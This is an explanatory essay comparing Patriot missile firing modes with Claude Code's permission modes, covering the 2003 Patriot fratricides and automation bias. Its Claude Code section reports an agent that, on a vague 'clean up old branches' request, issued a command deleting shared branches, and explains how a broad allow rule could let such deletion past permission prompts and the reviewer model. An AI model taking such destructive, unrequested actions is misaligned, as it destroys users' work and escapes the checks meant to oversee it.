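# Default autonomy settings and operator trust, from the Patriot missile system to AI agents

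## Patriot's firing modes, agent permission modes and the terms used to compare them

An autonomy setting determines what an automated system may do without a person's approval. The default is the setting that applies unless someone chooses another. Since the US Army's Patriot missile system entered service in 1984, its crews have been able to have it wait for permission before each shot or fire unless somebody stops it. Coding agents, which use an AI model to do software work by editing files and running commands, offer a similar choice. Their users can approve each action or let the agent carry on alone.

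Patriot batteries shot down a British and an American aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. In *Patriot Wars* (2017), John Hawley, an engineering psychologist who has worked on Patriot for the Army since the late 1970s, counted unwarranted trust in the automation among the major causes. Coding agents usually risk lost work or leaked passwords, and the choice of default is still unsettled. In 2026 the AI company Anthropic changed the default of its agent, Claude Code, from asking the user for approval to asking a second AI model. Comparing the two cases requires care because "automatic", "autonomous" and "auto" each mean something different.

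### A Patriot battery and its targets

Patriot's basic fighting unit is the battery. According to *Patriot*, an overview by the Washington research institute CSIS, a typical battery has a radar, an engagement control station, several launchers, and vehicles for power and support. Eighteen countries operate the system.

The radar faces the expected threat and steers its beam electronically instead of rotating. The control station, a shelter on the back of a truck, is the only part of the battery with people in it during an air battle, according to the U.S. Army's early field manual *Operations and Training Patriot* (1987). An officer and an enlisted soldier work at two consoles, and another soldier runs the radios. One console operator starts and watches engagements, while the other makes sure the battery does not engage friendly aircraft. They control up to eight launchers. Each launcher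 holds four older PAC-2 missiles or sixteen newer PAC-3 missiles, according to the U.S. Army's *Patriot Air Defense System*.

A battalion has up to six batteries, and its headquarters has a similar station but no radar. The headquarters compares the tracks its batteries report with tracks from neighboring battalions and the brigade above, then sends the batteries what those units already know about a target's identity.

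The battery has to distinguish several kinds of target. Aircraft may be hostile or friendly. The U.S. Army's *Patriot Battalion and Battery Operations* (1997) explains that tactical ballistic missiles burn their rockets only at the start of the flight and then follow a ballistic path, while cruise missiles have air-breathing engines like an airplane's and may fly very low. An anti-radiation missile homes in on radar emissions, so it threatens the battery itself, and a crew that believes one is coming has a strong reason to fire quickly. Time is short in any case. *Patriot Missile Supervisory Control Study* (Bertuccelli, 2004), a presentation for an MIT course, gives a flight time of six to seven minutes for one Iraqi ballistic missile and three to four for another. It also estimates that a missed missile could kill thousands of people. A mistaken shot could kill the crew of a friendly aircraft,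 and the military term for mistakenly attacking one's own or allied forces is fratricide.

### One engagement in each mode

The 1987 manual divides an engagement into nine steps, from the radar search to checking whether the target was destroyed. Most of the work before launch is the same in both firing modes, and the computer does most of it.

Once the radar has a stable track on a target, the software assigns the target an identity. The most direct test is identification friend or foe (IFF), in which the battery sends a coded radio query that a friendly aircraft should answer with the right code. A valid answer in Mode 4, the military mode of the day, made the target a "true friend" whatever the software had concluded before. No answer is much weaker evidence, since a friendly aircraft with a faulty IFF set is silent too. For targets that didn't answer, the software added up points for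 other evidence, such as flying in a safe corridor (friendly) or entering a prohibited area (hostile). It used the total to classify the target as a friend, an assumed friend, an unknown or a hostile. Operators could assign identities by hand, but the U.S. Army preferred the automatic method as faster and more consistent.

The crew could next choose which targets the system was allowed to engage automatically. "Weapons free" allowed hostile and unknown targets, "weapons tight" allowed only hostile ones, and "weapons hold" allowed none. If the crew pressed none of the three switches, weapons tight applied, which made it a default in the strictest sense.

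The computer then worked out whether the target threatened anything the battery was defending, and how long the crew had left to launch. It calculated this by subtracting the time a missile needed to reach the target from the time the target needed to reach the defended place. If an aircraft was 90 seconds from an airfield and a missile would take 60 seconds to meet it, the crew had 30 seconds to launch. The software placed the threats in a "to-be-engaged queue", ordered mainly by the importance of what they threatened, and re-evaluated the queue every second.

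The two modes differ at this step. In semi-automatic mode, an operator selects a target, normally the one at the top of the queue, and presses a button to engage it. If the operator does nothing, Patriot does not fire, and once the remaining time falls below zero, the target may reach the airfield before any missile can stop it.

In automatic mode, the system engages the targets on the queue by itself while operators monitor it. In Hawley's account of the decision cycle, the system fires unless an operator halts the engagement, and an operator can still abort the missile in flight. Automatic mode also removes some human judgment about timing. The software could predict that a hill would hide a target from the radar before the missile arrived, and the manual advised operators to hold such shots back when they could, but in automatic mode the system fired anyway.

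It is hard to say in general how long the human step takes. Bertuccelli allowed roughly 20 seconds for detection, 10 to 60 seconds for the crew to verify the launch and identify the target, and 20 seconds to choose a launcher and load the missile with data, for a total of 50 to 100 seconds. Automatic mode does not have to wait for the crew's verification and identification.

### Consent, exception and the control loop

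Patriot's semi-automatic mode is what automation researchers call management by consent, in which the system acts only if a person approves. Its automatic mode is management by exception, in which the system acts unless a person stops it. If the operator hesitates, the system holds fire in semi-automatic mode but can fire in automatic mode.

Two related terms describe the person's role. Under in-the-loop control, people keep selected key functions and make all or most of the decisions. Under on-the-loop control, also called supervisory control, the system runs the process while a person sets goals, monitors it and steps in when needed. Hawley classifies Patriot's semi-automatic mode as in-the-loop control. Automatic mode is on-the-loop control, but he considers it a poor example because it is mostly all-or-none and gives operators few points at which they can influence the engagement logic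 short of stopping it.

These labels describe what a person can do, which may be more than the person does. In semi-automatic mode, the computer identifies targets and ranks them in a list before the operator decides. An operator who always approves the top item is formally in the loop but adds very little. Hawley regards an automated system with a poorly trained crew as fully automated in practice.

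### Automatic fire and autonomous batteries

"Autonomous" has a separate meaning in air defense, where a battery operates autonomously when it lacks full links to its headquarters, perhaps because of jamming, or because the headquarters is moving or has been destroyed. This doesn't determine its firing mode. A fully connected battery can fire automatically, and one that has lost its links can wait for an operator's consent before every shot. The 1987 manual treats the two as separate settings. For the battalion to engage targets automatically through a battery, the battery had to be both in automatic mode and under centralized control.

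Both settings affect the risk of fratricide, but in different ways. A battery without its links loses what other units know about a target, so its crew decides with poorer information, though neighboring batteries could still exchange tracks directly. Automatic mode doesn't affect the crew's information, but it changes what happens if they don't react.

Accounts of 2003 often confuse the two. SpaceNews, reporting on a Pentagon advisory panel, wrote that Patriot systems in Iraq "were given too much autonomy". An air defense officer could take that to mean that radio links were missing. But the panel also said that troops should have played a greater role in choosing targets, which suggests that it meant the firing mode. Hawley uses "autonomy" in a third sense, for a system that people can neither guide nor interrupt, and by that definition Patriot is only "near-autonomous".

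### One branch deletion under four permission settings

Software developers keep a project's files and their history in a repository. A branch is a separate line of work inside it, and deleting a branch from the shared copy of the repository can destroy work that nobody has saved elsewhere. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, which draws on the company's incident log, describes a user who asked the agent to "clean up old branches". The agent listed the branches in the shared copy, built a pattern to match the old ones and issued a command to delete them. The user may have meant only the branches on their own machine.

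In Manual mode, Claude Code stops before running a command like this and shows a permission prompt, a request for the user to approve that one action. The branches are safe until the user answers. This is management by consent, and its known weakness is approval fatigue, in which users pay less attention as approval requests accumulate.

Users can reduce the number of prompts with an allow rule, a saved setting that lets a type of action run without a prompt. Suppose a user has saved a rule for every command that begins with "git push", which developers routinely use to upload their work. Git, the program that manages the repository, can also delete a shared branch with a form of this command, and the rule would let that deletion run without a prompt. The user consented in advance to the whole category of commands, probably with uploads in mind.

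In automated review, which Claude Code calls auto mode, a second model decides whether an action may run. Anthropic expects it to block this deletion because the request was vague and the action was destructive and irreversible. The agent receives the refusal and looks for another way to do the job, without needing the user at the keyboard. According to *Permission modes*, Anthropic's documentation for these settings, a user can clear many such blocks by naming the action and its specific target, but a general go-ahead is not enough. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to prompting the user. When it enters auto mode, Claude Code suspends only the broadest allow rules, such as one that permits every shell command. A rule that is still in force usually approves an action before the reviewer sees it, so the careless "git push" rule could let the deletion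 through here as well.

Bypass mode removes the prompts and adds no other check, so the branch deletion runs at once. Claude Code still enforces rules that forbid an action outright, and by default it still prompts the user before running commands that would wipe their home directory. Anthropic advises using this mode only in isolated environments where the agent cannot damage the host machine.

Auto mode and Patriot's automatic mode are thus less alike than their names suggest. Once Patriot's software has wrongly labeled a target hostile and eligible, the main remaining safeguard in automatic mode is a person who notices in time, whereas in auto mode another model examines the action before it runs. Bypass mode is closer to Patriot's automatic mode, but the match is still loose because Patriot will not automatically fire at a target it has identified as a friend, and its operators are on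 duty to watch.

### What a default decides

A default determines who acts first, what happens if the operator doesn't respond, and who has to change the setting if they want something different. A designer can change one of these without changing the others.

A request and a veto differ in who acts first. In Patriot's semi-automatic mode and an agent's Manual mode, the person decides before the machine acts. In Patriot's automatic mode and an agent's bypass mode, the machine acts first, and the person has to notice the action, judge it and interrupt it.

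Even when a system requests approval before acting, what happens if nobody answers can vary. An ordinary Claude Code prompt waits for an answer. In runs without a user present, Claude Code by default denies actions that need approval and haven't been approved in advance. When the agent tries to delete something like the home directory in auto or bypass mode, the terminal shows a prompt with a two-minute countdown, and Claude Code refuses the command if nobody answers. If Anthropic had instead let the command run when the countdown ended, the prompt would have worked by exception. In automated review, the action does not run if the second model returns no verdict.

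Waiting for approval is also riskier in missile defense than in coding. Deleting a branch an hour late does little harm, but a Patriot crew that waits may lose the airfield it is defending, so an approval rule that suits a coding agent could be dangerous in a missile battery.

The effort of changing the setting falls on whoever wants something other than the default. When Anthropic released auto mode, developers had to turn it on with a special option at startup, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*. In current versions, terminal sessions normally start in auto mode, and users who want prompts press a key combination or save a preference. Both modes were available before and after this change. Under the 1987 manual, Patriot operators were to select the firing mode according to their unit's standing procedures, so the default at the console came from a written order, and an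 operator who preferred the other mode had to persuade superiors.

### Three ways to go wrong with automation

Automation bias means accepting an automated system's output, or missing something it fails to flag, because of inadequate checking. Examples are a Patriot operator who takes the label "hostile" as settled and a developer who overlooks a harmful command because no warning appeared.

Complacency means checking an automated system less than its real error rate warrants, so rare checks on a system that almost never fails may be reasonable. Hawley associates complacency with long periods of successful operation, during which people stop making checks that would otherwise be advisable.

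A mode error is an action that would be right in one mode but is taken while the system is in another. Before the second shootdown of 2003, an officer ordered launchers to "ready" only as preparation, but the batteries were in automatic mode, where a ready launcher could fire without further orders. A similar, minor error is possible in Claude Code. Shift+Tab normally switches between permission modes, but when the agent has presented a plan and is waiting for a decision, the same keys approve the plan.

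## What the investigations of the 2003 Patriot shootdowns found

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot was used to stop ballistic missiles. According to the Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US Secretary of Defense, it had no assigned role against aircraft, although batteries could fire at anti-radiation missiles in self-defense. No Iraqi aircraft flew during the war, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing*, so almost any aircraft a battery detected was friendly. Patriot batteries twice misidentified a friendly aircraft as a missile and shot it down, killing three airmen in total. In a third incident, an American pilot mistook a Patriot battery for an Iraqi one and fired at it.

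Most of the evidence comes from four investigations. A Royal Air Force board of inquiry, with access to American witness statements, examined the loss of the British aircraft, and the British government published a short summary. US Central Command, which ran the war, released brief findings on both shootdowns. A US Army board's reports remain classified, but Hawley read board documents for a study requested by an Army general and has quoted from them. The Defense Science Board reviewed Patriot's performance in the war as a whole, and its full report is also classified.

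### The British Tornado

At 2:48 a.m. local time on March 23 (still March 22 in the British records), a Patriot missile hit a Royal Air Force Tornado returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait, instantly killing both crew members, Kevin Main and David Williams. The fullest public account is the UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004).

The Patriot crew was watching for ballistic missiles when the Tornado, the second of a pair, began its descent. Its flight path matched the description of an anti-radiation missile in Patriot's software, and a symbol on the crew's screen showed one coming straight at them. The battery sent an IFF query and got no answer. The crew had about a minute to decide whether to engage, and they launched, which the rules of engagement allowed as self-defense.

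Patriot's criteria for identifying anti-radiation missiles were very broad because they covered the many types available worldwide. The British board thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the weapons Iraq was known to have. It also faulted the rules of engagement, which did not stop a crew from firing at a friendly aircraft once the software had misclassified it as a missile.

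A power failure in the Tornado probably caused the missing IFF reply. Ground crew had checked the encrypted Mode 4 system before the engines started and found it working. A British missile unit that regularly tested departing aircraft logged no fault. But the board found no firm evidence that the aircraft had answered any query during the mission, and learned that the cockpit might not display certain power failures. It ruled out that the navigator had switched the system off. It concluded that a Mode 4 reply would have prevented both the false classification and the launch.

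Coalition aircraft also used Mode 1, an unencrypted code, but the battery had not loaded the Mode 1 codes. Its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so it reached its battalion headquarters by radio through a neighboring battery. The board believed this might have made the codes harder to obtain, and it counted their absence as a contributory factor. It is less clear how much the codes would have helped, because if the power failure disabled the Tornado's whole IFF set, the aircraft would not have answered a Mode 1 query either.

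The missing equipment also left the crew without a wide view of the airspace. The board thought that with a better picture, the crew would have been more likely to recognize a friendly aircraft with a broken IFF set. In an MIT thesis on the accident, *A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention*, McCarthy (2013) points out that the battery depended on a single means of identifying the target, Mode 4, and that it failed. The crew did check for a Mode 4 reply before firing, but they would have expected no reply from a real missile either, so the check could not expose the mistake.

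Training made the crew less likely to wait. The Army taught Patriot crews, in the Ministry's words, to "react quickly, engage early and to trust the Patriot system". Their training covered generic threats, with little on the weapons Iraq had or on recognizing false alarms. The board judged that Patriot would have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed, so waiting would probably have saved the aircraft.

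Accounts differ on how long the crew had to decide whether to fire on the Tornado. Hawley's *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (2007), a review of the Army's work on fitting the system to its operators, gives less than ten seconds, while the British account gives a minute. The British figure may start from an earlier point in the engagement, but neither account specifies how the time was measured. Ten seconds would have left the crew time to do little except accept or reject the symbol, but in a minute it could also have tried to ask headquarters about the track over the relay.

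Central Command concluded that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and within the rules, according to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). It found no negligence and disciplined nobody. The British defense minister Caplin (2004) told Parliament that the shootdown had no single cause.

### Whether the Tornado crew chose to fire

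The Ministry lists eight groups of contributory factors. One is "autonomous Patriot battery operation", which refers to the battery's missing links to headquarters. The Ministry never names the firing mode, but its wording fits semi-automatic mode better than automatic mode because it suggests that the crew authorized the shot. It says that the crew had a minute "to decide whether to engage", that they "launched the missile", and that the outcome might have changed if they had "delayed firing".

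Hawley traces both shootdowns to the Army's use of automatic mode. He writes that after the Tornado was shot down, commanders changed the state of the launchers so that the system could "remain" in automatic mode, which implies that at least some batteries were already using it. The Defense Science Board called the wartime operating protocol "largely automatic", which could refer to automatic target identification as well as automatic fire. In a 2004 presentation, Bertuccelli says only that the shootdowns were "believed to be" in automatic mode.

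Both accounts could be right if the setting varied by type of target. Hawley says the batteries in the later F/A-18 shootdown were in automatic mode for tactical ballistic missiles. A battery set up that way might still have needed an operator's consent to fire at an anti-radiation missile, and the system had misclassified the Tornado as one. No public finding confirms that the battery that shot down the Tornado was set up this way. The British board had the witness statements and said the crew fired, so the launch more likely required consent, but the firing mode remains unproven.

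### The F-16 that fired on a battery

A day or two later (accounts give both March 24 and 25), a Patriot radar locked onto a US Air Force F-16 about 30 miles south of the Iraqi city of Najaf. The pilot fired at the radar with an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar signals. The missile damaged the radar and hurt nobody, according to NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*.

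The Defense Science Board says that the pilot believed the battery was an enemy missile system. Philip Coyle, a former Pentagon testing director, told the Los Angeles Times that the pilot had done the right thing. He said the pilot probably knew a ground radar was tracking the aircraft but may not have known whose it was. Other pilots had the same problem. Trench Art's *In 2003, a U.S. Air Force F-16 and a U.S. Army Missile* quotes one F-16 pilot who complained that Patriots "were locking us up on a regular basis".

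This incident provides little evidence about Patriot's firing mode, because the battery never launched and nobody has shown publicly that it was about to. The pilot was in a similar position to the crew that shot down the Tornado. Both had seconds or minutes to act on a warning that they were about to be hit, and neither could easily identify the apparent attacker.

### The Navy F/A-18

After the Tornado was lost, commanders had batteries put their launchers on standby. Patriot stayed in automatic mode but could not fire until somebody returned a launcher to ready. According to Hawley, commanders apparently wanted a "second look" before each shot. Returning a launcher to ready now amounted to consenting to fire, but an officer could still give the order intending only to prepare the launcher for use.

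Just after midnight on April 2, two F/A-18s were returning to the carrier USS Kitty Hawk from a bombing mission. According to the research organization CNA (2018), an E-3C radar surveillance aircraft tracked them and reported them as friendly. Patriot also tracked them but listed them as unknown and did not match its tracks with the E-3C's.

A battery then reported one of the aircraft to battalion headquarters as an incoming Iraqi missile, and headquarters marked the flight path as a missile track. Seconds later, a battery closer to the front detected the same "missile", and its crew concluded that they and the troops they were defending were the target. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) quotes Central Command's finding that the matching reports made the operators "increasingly confident". The operators also had reason to expect an attack, because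 the batteries had moved north to protect advancing troops against explicit threats of chemical weapons.

At headquarters, the tactical director, the officer running the battalion's air battle, ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." According to Hawley, the director only wanted to prepare for an engagement. But the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, the system had already classified a target as one, and only the standby setting was keeping it from firing. Within seconds of the order, Patriot fired two missiles, which killed the pilot, Nathan White.

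Press reports differ on what headquarters ordered. The Washington Post wrote that headquarters ordered the launch of two missiles. According to the Central Command summary, which NBC News quoted, headquarters had ordered the battery "to launch status", two missiles had launched, and the staff had violated the procedures for obtaining that status. The quoted version fits Hawley's and CNA's accounts better than the Post's paraphrase does. Central Command did not say which procedures the staff had violated.

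This was a mode error, because the same order would not have fired any missiles in semi-automatic mode. Hawley thinks the tactical director either did not know the batteries were in automatic mode or forgot under pressure.

Sources also disagree about the false track. CNA says that Patriot simply misclassified the aircraft itself as a missile. Hawley says that electromagnetic interference between radars created the track and that there was no object behind it. In his account, the interceptor, a PAC-3 that turns on its own radar seeker near the end of its flight, searched for a ballistic missile and found the F/A-18 instead. *Machine Failing* (2024), an article on software in military accidents, supports Hawley's explanation. It describes how pulses from Patriot radars that stood close together and followed the same aircraft could produce "ghost tracks" that looked like missile trajectories.

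If the two radars were interfering with each other, one fault could have produced both reports. In that case, the second battery's report added much less evidence of a missile than the operators thought. The two reports together would have been good evidence if the detections had been independent.

*Blue On Blue* (Riggs, 2004), an investigation by a Texas television reporter who had traveled with the battalion, explains that operators could have pressed one key to see whether the target was moving at the speed of a missile or an aircraft. The Patriot missiles launched before anyone checked the speed. CNA also criticizes the earlier monitoring, noting that the operator who gave the order had not been following the available information, which included evidence that the aircraft were friendly.

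According to Riggs's unnamed sources, another crew, about 100 miles to the south, had more time to respond when the second F/A-18 changed from an unknown target to a ballistic missile on its screen. The crew had orders to launch, but its officers waited to examine the flight data and did not fire. The next day, fifteen tracks, probably friendly aircraft, appeared at once as ballistic missiles on the screen of the battery that had shot down White's aircraft. The battery had lost contact with headquarters and had the authority to shoot, but its commanders no longer trusted the display and held fire.

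The two shootdowns thus had different causes. If the British account is right, the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado meant to fire but was wrong about the target, having accepted the software's label after the only identification check they had left. Better information or more time could have corrected their decision. In the F/A-18 case, the tactical director had also accepted a false label but did not yet mean to fire. Making clear to the director that a ready launcher would fire by itself would have been enough to prevent that launch.

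### Two aircraft in 41,000 sorties

Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties (individual flights) during the 30 days that the Defense Science Board examined. Patriot shot down two of the aircraft, or roughly one per 20,000 sorties. But US Patriot units made only 11 engagements in the war, nine against real ballistic missiles and two (18%) against friendly aircraft.

Both figures are correct, but they measure different risks. On each flight, a pilot had about a 0.005% chance of being shot down by Patriot. An operator who knew only that Patriot was about to fire should have estimated about an 18% chance that the target was friendly.

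The gap comes from the base rate, the ratio of friendly to hostile objects in the sky. There were more than 4,000 friendly sorties for every missile that Patriot engaged. Even a very low error rate produces some mistakes across that many flights, and because Patriot engaged only nine real missiles, two mistakes were a large share of its engagements.

If Patriot had instead engaged 900 real missiles and still shot down two friendly aircraft in 41,000 sorties, fratricides would have made up 2 of 902 engagements, or about 0.2%. An operator who trusted the software would have been right far more often, even though the software would have been no better at recognizing friendly aircraft. With only nine real missiles, the error rate would have had to fall to about one in 450,000 sorties for fratricides to make up 1% of engagements. The Defense Science Board made a similar point when it said that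 automatic operation and trust in the software suited heavy missile attacks but were a poor match for this war.

The error rate per sortie is only a rough measure, because some flights never came near a Patriot battery while others passed several. The Board estimated that the roughly 60 deployed batteries had millions of opportunities to observe a friendly aircraft, which makes the error rate per observation even lower than the rate per sortie.

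However, counting shootdowns leaves out every false label that did not lead to a launch. Riggs reports hundreds of false missile tracks. Boese's *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited* says Central Command counted about fifteen real Iraqi missiles, of which Patriot engaged nine and let six pass because of where they were going to land. If Riggs is right, false tracks greatly outnumbered real missiles, and a missile symbol deserved much less trust than the 18% figure suggests.

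Some sources give the fratricide rate as three in twelve, or 25%. *Machine Failing* gets this figure by counting the F-16 incident as a twelfth engagement. That is reasonable for counting friendly-fire incidents involving Patriot, and the Defense Science Board also lists three. But Patriot fired in only two of them, so two in eleven better measures the share of its engagements that hit friendly aircraft. Both figures are imprecise. Treating the eleven engagements as a random sample gives a standard 95% confidence interval of about 2% to 52% for the fratricide rate.

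### How much the firing mode mattered

The IFF failure is the strongest candidate for the decisive cause of the Tornado shootdown, since the British board concluded that a reply would have prevented the launch. The weakness was also well known. The Defense Science Board wrote that Mode 4 had performed badly in many training exercises, and it was "puzzled" that nobody had fixed it. Boese reports that Patriot had also targeted friendly aircraft twice in a March 2000 exercise and made further simulated engagements of friendly forces in April 2002. But a working IFF set may not have helped the F/A-18, because if the track was a ghost, there was no aircraft at that position to answer a query.

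Airspace planning contributed to the loss of the Tornado. Its crew followed the published speeds and heights for returning to base, but the planners had not considered where the Patriot batteries were and where their missiles could reach. The British board thought the planners might have chosen a different route if they had had that information. A procedure existed for aircraft with a failed IFF set, but it could not help a crew that did not know its set had failed. The Defense Science Board recommended safe return corridors.

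Poor links with other systems contributed to both losses. The Defense Science Board wrote that a battery could be "very much alone" on the battlefield. The Tornado battery lacked equipment that would have given it a wider view. In the F/A-18 case, the E-3C had reported the aircraft as friendly, but Patriot did not match that report to its own track of the aircraft.

The Army board focused more on the crews. According to Hawley, who quotes its classified reports, the board criticized training that emphasized "rote drills" over judgment and called Patriot "too lethal" for crews trained to such a limited standard. *Machine Failing* places the problem earlier, in a development process that tested what operators could do only when it was too late to change the design. Hawley's own account of how the Army came to rely on automatic mode also begins years before the war.

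Semi-automatic mode probably would not have saved the Tornado. The battery may already have been using it. If the battery was in automatic mode, a consent requirement would have left the decision to the same crew, who would have seen the same symbol on the screen and received no reply from the aircraft. They would probably have approved the shot. If they had hesitated, the battery would have held fire, perhaps long enough for Patriot to reclassify the target, but the Army had trained this crew to act fast.

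The case for semi-automatic mode is stronger with the F/A-18, because someone would have had to decide to shoot after the launchers were ready. In those few extra seconds, an operator might have pressed the key that showed the target's speed, as the officers of the southern battery apparently had time to do. But two batteries and a headquarters agreed that a missile was coming, possibly with a chemical warhead, and the crew believed it was aimed at them, so they might have approved the launch at once. Semi-automatic mode would almost certainly have prevented the accidental launch, but the crew could still have fired intentionally.

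Patriot engaged all nine Iraqi missiles that threatened the areas it was defending. The Defense Science Board counted eight of these engagements as definite successes and the ninth as probable, and none of the missiles caused damage or deaths. Nobody knows whether crews who had to approve each shot would have done as well, but Hawley himself considers ballistic missile engagements too complex and too fast for semi-automatic mode, which requires that approval.

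A compromise would have been to allow automatic fire only against ballistic missiles and require operator consent for everything else. This might have given the Tornado a slightly better chance, unless its battery was already working this way. It would not have helped the F/A-18, because Patriot had classified it as a ballistic missile, the type of target for which automatic fire is hardest to give up. How well a default based on target type works depends on how accurately the software classifies targets.

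After White's death, commanders barred fully automatic launcher modes, according to Trench Art. Hawley writes that the Air Force took away the batteries' authority to fire, even in self-defense. Patriot did not fire again during the war, but Iraq also launched no more ballistic missiles that Patriot needed to stop, so the restrictions were never tested against one.

### Missing records and the disputed reprimand

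The Defense Science Board warned that there was often too little data to establish the exact causes of the incidents. Riggs reports that none of the electronic data recorders in the battalion involved in the F/A-18 shootdown were working, which would partly explain the lack of data. The published findings also don't include how many batteries used each firing mode, so nobody outside the classified investigations can compare the modes' error rates. Even with those counts, two shootdowns would be too few for a useful comparison.

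Investigators also knew the outcome when they looked for its causes. Broad classification criteria, unreliable IFF and trusting crews were probably present on many nights when nothing went wrong, and a list of contributory factors cannot show how much each one raised the risk. The British board's judgment that a delay would probably have saved the Tornado is useful, but the Patriot crew could not have known this at the time, and the same delay could have killed them if the symbol on their display had been accurate.

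In the F/A-18 case, the Army board recommended that a general formally reprimand the tactical director for failing to terminate the engagement after the missiles had launched. The board held that there was enough evidence by then to terminate it. Hawley calls this an obvious example of hindsight bias and considers the reprimand unwarranted. He argues that both crews had done what the Army trained them to do, and he doubts that the crew that fired knew for certain that it had hit an F/A-18.

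The timing supports Hawley. According to NBC News, White's father said the missiles destroyed the aircraft less than ten seconds after his son saw them launch. In that time the director would have had to realize that an order meant as preparation had started an attack, doubt a target that two batteries had reported, and have the missiles aborted. The case for criticizing what happened before the launch is stronger. By CNA's account, the operator gave the order without examining the track.

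Central Command took more than 20 months to release its findings because its commander had asked for a review of them. In December 2004 its spokeswoman told The Washington Post that no disciplinary action was warranted, though she did not know how the review had turned out.

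## How the Army came to rely on automatic mode

According to Hawley, the Army's guidance when Patriot entered service in 1984 was to leave automatic mode off. By 2003, at least some batteries were using it in combat. Most of the public account of that change comes from Hawley, who studied the system before its release, warned about automatic mode in 1992, and worked on the Army Research Laboratory's review of the shootdowns with his colleague Anna Mares. Few people outside the classified investigations know the subject as well, but he also has a stake in the account, because it shows his warning was right.

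### Control logic from a nuclear missile shield

Patriot's semi-automatic mode was a modest advance on Hawk, the air defense system that came before it. But an engineer at Patriot's main contractor told Hawley that the company had adapted the logic for automatic mode from Safeguard, the first operational American system for shooting down ballistic missiles. The United States deployed Safeguard briefly in the 1970s and then gave it up in an arms control treaty. Safeguard was designed to intercept the first salvo of a nuclear war at the edge of space, and its computer ran most of the battle automatically once people had given the go-ahead.

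Hawley considers this a sensible design for Safeguard, since a country under nuclear attack will accept a high risk of error. Patriot works at lower altitudes, in more crowded airspace, where the software is much more likely to mistake one kind of object for another. Engineers call software "brittle" when it handles clear cases well but unusual or ambiguous ones badly. Logic that was adequate for Safeguard could be brittle in Patriot, where ambiguous cases were more common.

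Even before 1984, some people in the Army wanted automatic to be the normal operating mode. Hawley's early studies supported their opponents, at least when the targets were ordinary aircraft. The designers kept automatic mode anyway because the Safeguard logic was available and some Cold War situations might have called for automatic operation.

The early guidance against using automatic mode is hard to confirm. The Army's 1987 field manual described both modes and left the choice to each unit's standing procedures, which does not read like a prohibition. Perhaps the restriction was in another document, or the Army had relaxed it by then. Either way, it was only a written policy. Every battery had automatic mode, and a commander could use it by changing a procedure.

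### What the Scud engagements could prove

From 1988 the Army upgraded Patriot to give it a limited ability to stop short-range ballistic missiles. Crews first used that ability against Iraqi Scuds in the 1991 Gulf War. These engagements were too fast and complicated for an operator to direct step by step, so the crews switched to automatic. According to *The Human Side of Automation* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2005), Patriot engaged ballistic missiles in both Gulf wars in a "fully automatic, operator-monitored mode".

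There was a good reason for this exception, but the Army drew a much wider conclusion from it. According to Hawley, the Army came out of the war "very full of itself", and self-congratulation led to complacency and then to unwarranted reliance on automatic mode. The Scud engagements could at best show that Patriot hit real missiles. They gave little evidence of how often it would mistake a friendly aircraft for a missile, the error that killed three airmen in 2003. Hawley mentions a number of anecdotal reports of close calls with friendly aircraft in 1991, which people attributed to classification errors in automatic mode. None ended in a shootdown, and users went on believing that the system would not confuse aircraft with missiles.

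Patriot's record against the Scuds was disputed. Hawley declines to judge it, but his notes cite testimony to Congress in which the scientist Theodore Postol argued that the miss rate was high. *Machine Failing* recounts one undisputed failure, in which a Scud hit a barracks at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 American soldiers. A timing error in Patriot's software had made its tracking less precise the longer the computer ran. Technical specialists knew about the error and had written a fix, but they gave the fix low priority because they did not expect crews to run the computer for so long without restarting it.

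Belief in Patriot's success lasted even though Dhahran had given people reason to doubt the software. In their 2005 paper, Hawley and colleagues wrote that the system's success against Iraqi missiles in 1991 had dramatically shown how useful it was to automate engagements. If researchers who had studied Patriot's weaknesses for two decades still held that view, a new operator was unlikely to question it.

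The need for speed gave crews a good reason to turn automatic mode on. After it appeared to succeed, anyone who wanted it off had to explain why, and had no shootdown to cite as evidence. In 2007 Hawley wrote that developers and users had "edged into" the situation of 2003 "by degrees", as the Army added more automation to deal with new threats. In this account, nobody had to decide outright that Patriot should fire unless a person objected.

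### The 1992 paper and its readers

In 1992, Hawley was working on automated command and control for the air defense center at Fort Bliss, Texas. After reading the research on how people work with automation, he concluded that the Army was heading for trouble if it kept using automatic mode. He raised the matter several times with the people who developed the system and its training, but "got nowhere". To focus these discussions, he wrote a paper that summarized the research and applied it to air defense, but it remained unpublished.

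Twelve years later, he gave a copy to the senior officer who had led the Army's inquiry into the shootdowns. A few days after that, he saw it on the desk of a warrant officer who had been one of the inquiry's main technical specialists. The warrant officer told him it had "predicted everything that happened to Patriot" in the war.

*The Human Side of Automation*, the published version, discusses the 2003 war and cites research from as late as 2004, so nobody can use it to check that remark. It lists general hazards of automation. For example, operators who believe a system is infallible stop making useful checks, and people who rarely control a system directly are slow to step in when it fails. These hazards fit the shootdowns well, but they would fit many other accidents too. Such a survey could include a warning that crews would trust a false label even if nobody foresaw that an aircraft's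 IFF set would fail over Kuwait. Hawley claims less for his field than the warrant officer did. He thinks specialists can predict the kinds of error that automation will produce, but are very poor at predicting when or how often those errors will occur.

Hawley's 1994 report, *Research Directions for Humans in Control of Automated Air Defense*, is better evidence that he issued a warning at the time. It covered work he had done for the Army as a contractor between October 1992 and September 1993. He named Patriot as a weapon whose operators had become supervisors of a computer. He wrote that such operators might be slow to notice an abnormal situation, and that their skills might have decayed too far for them to intervene quickly when they had to.

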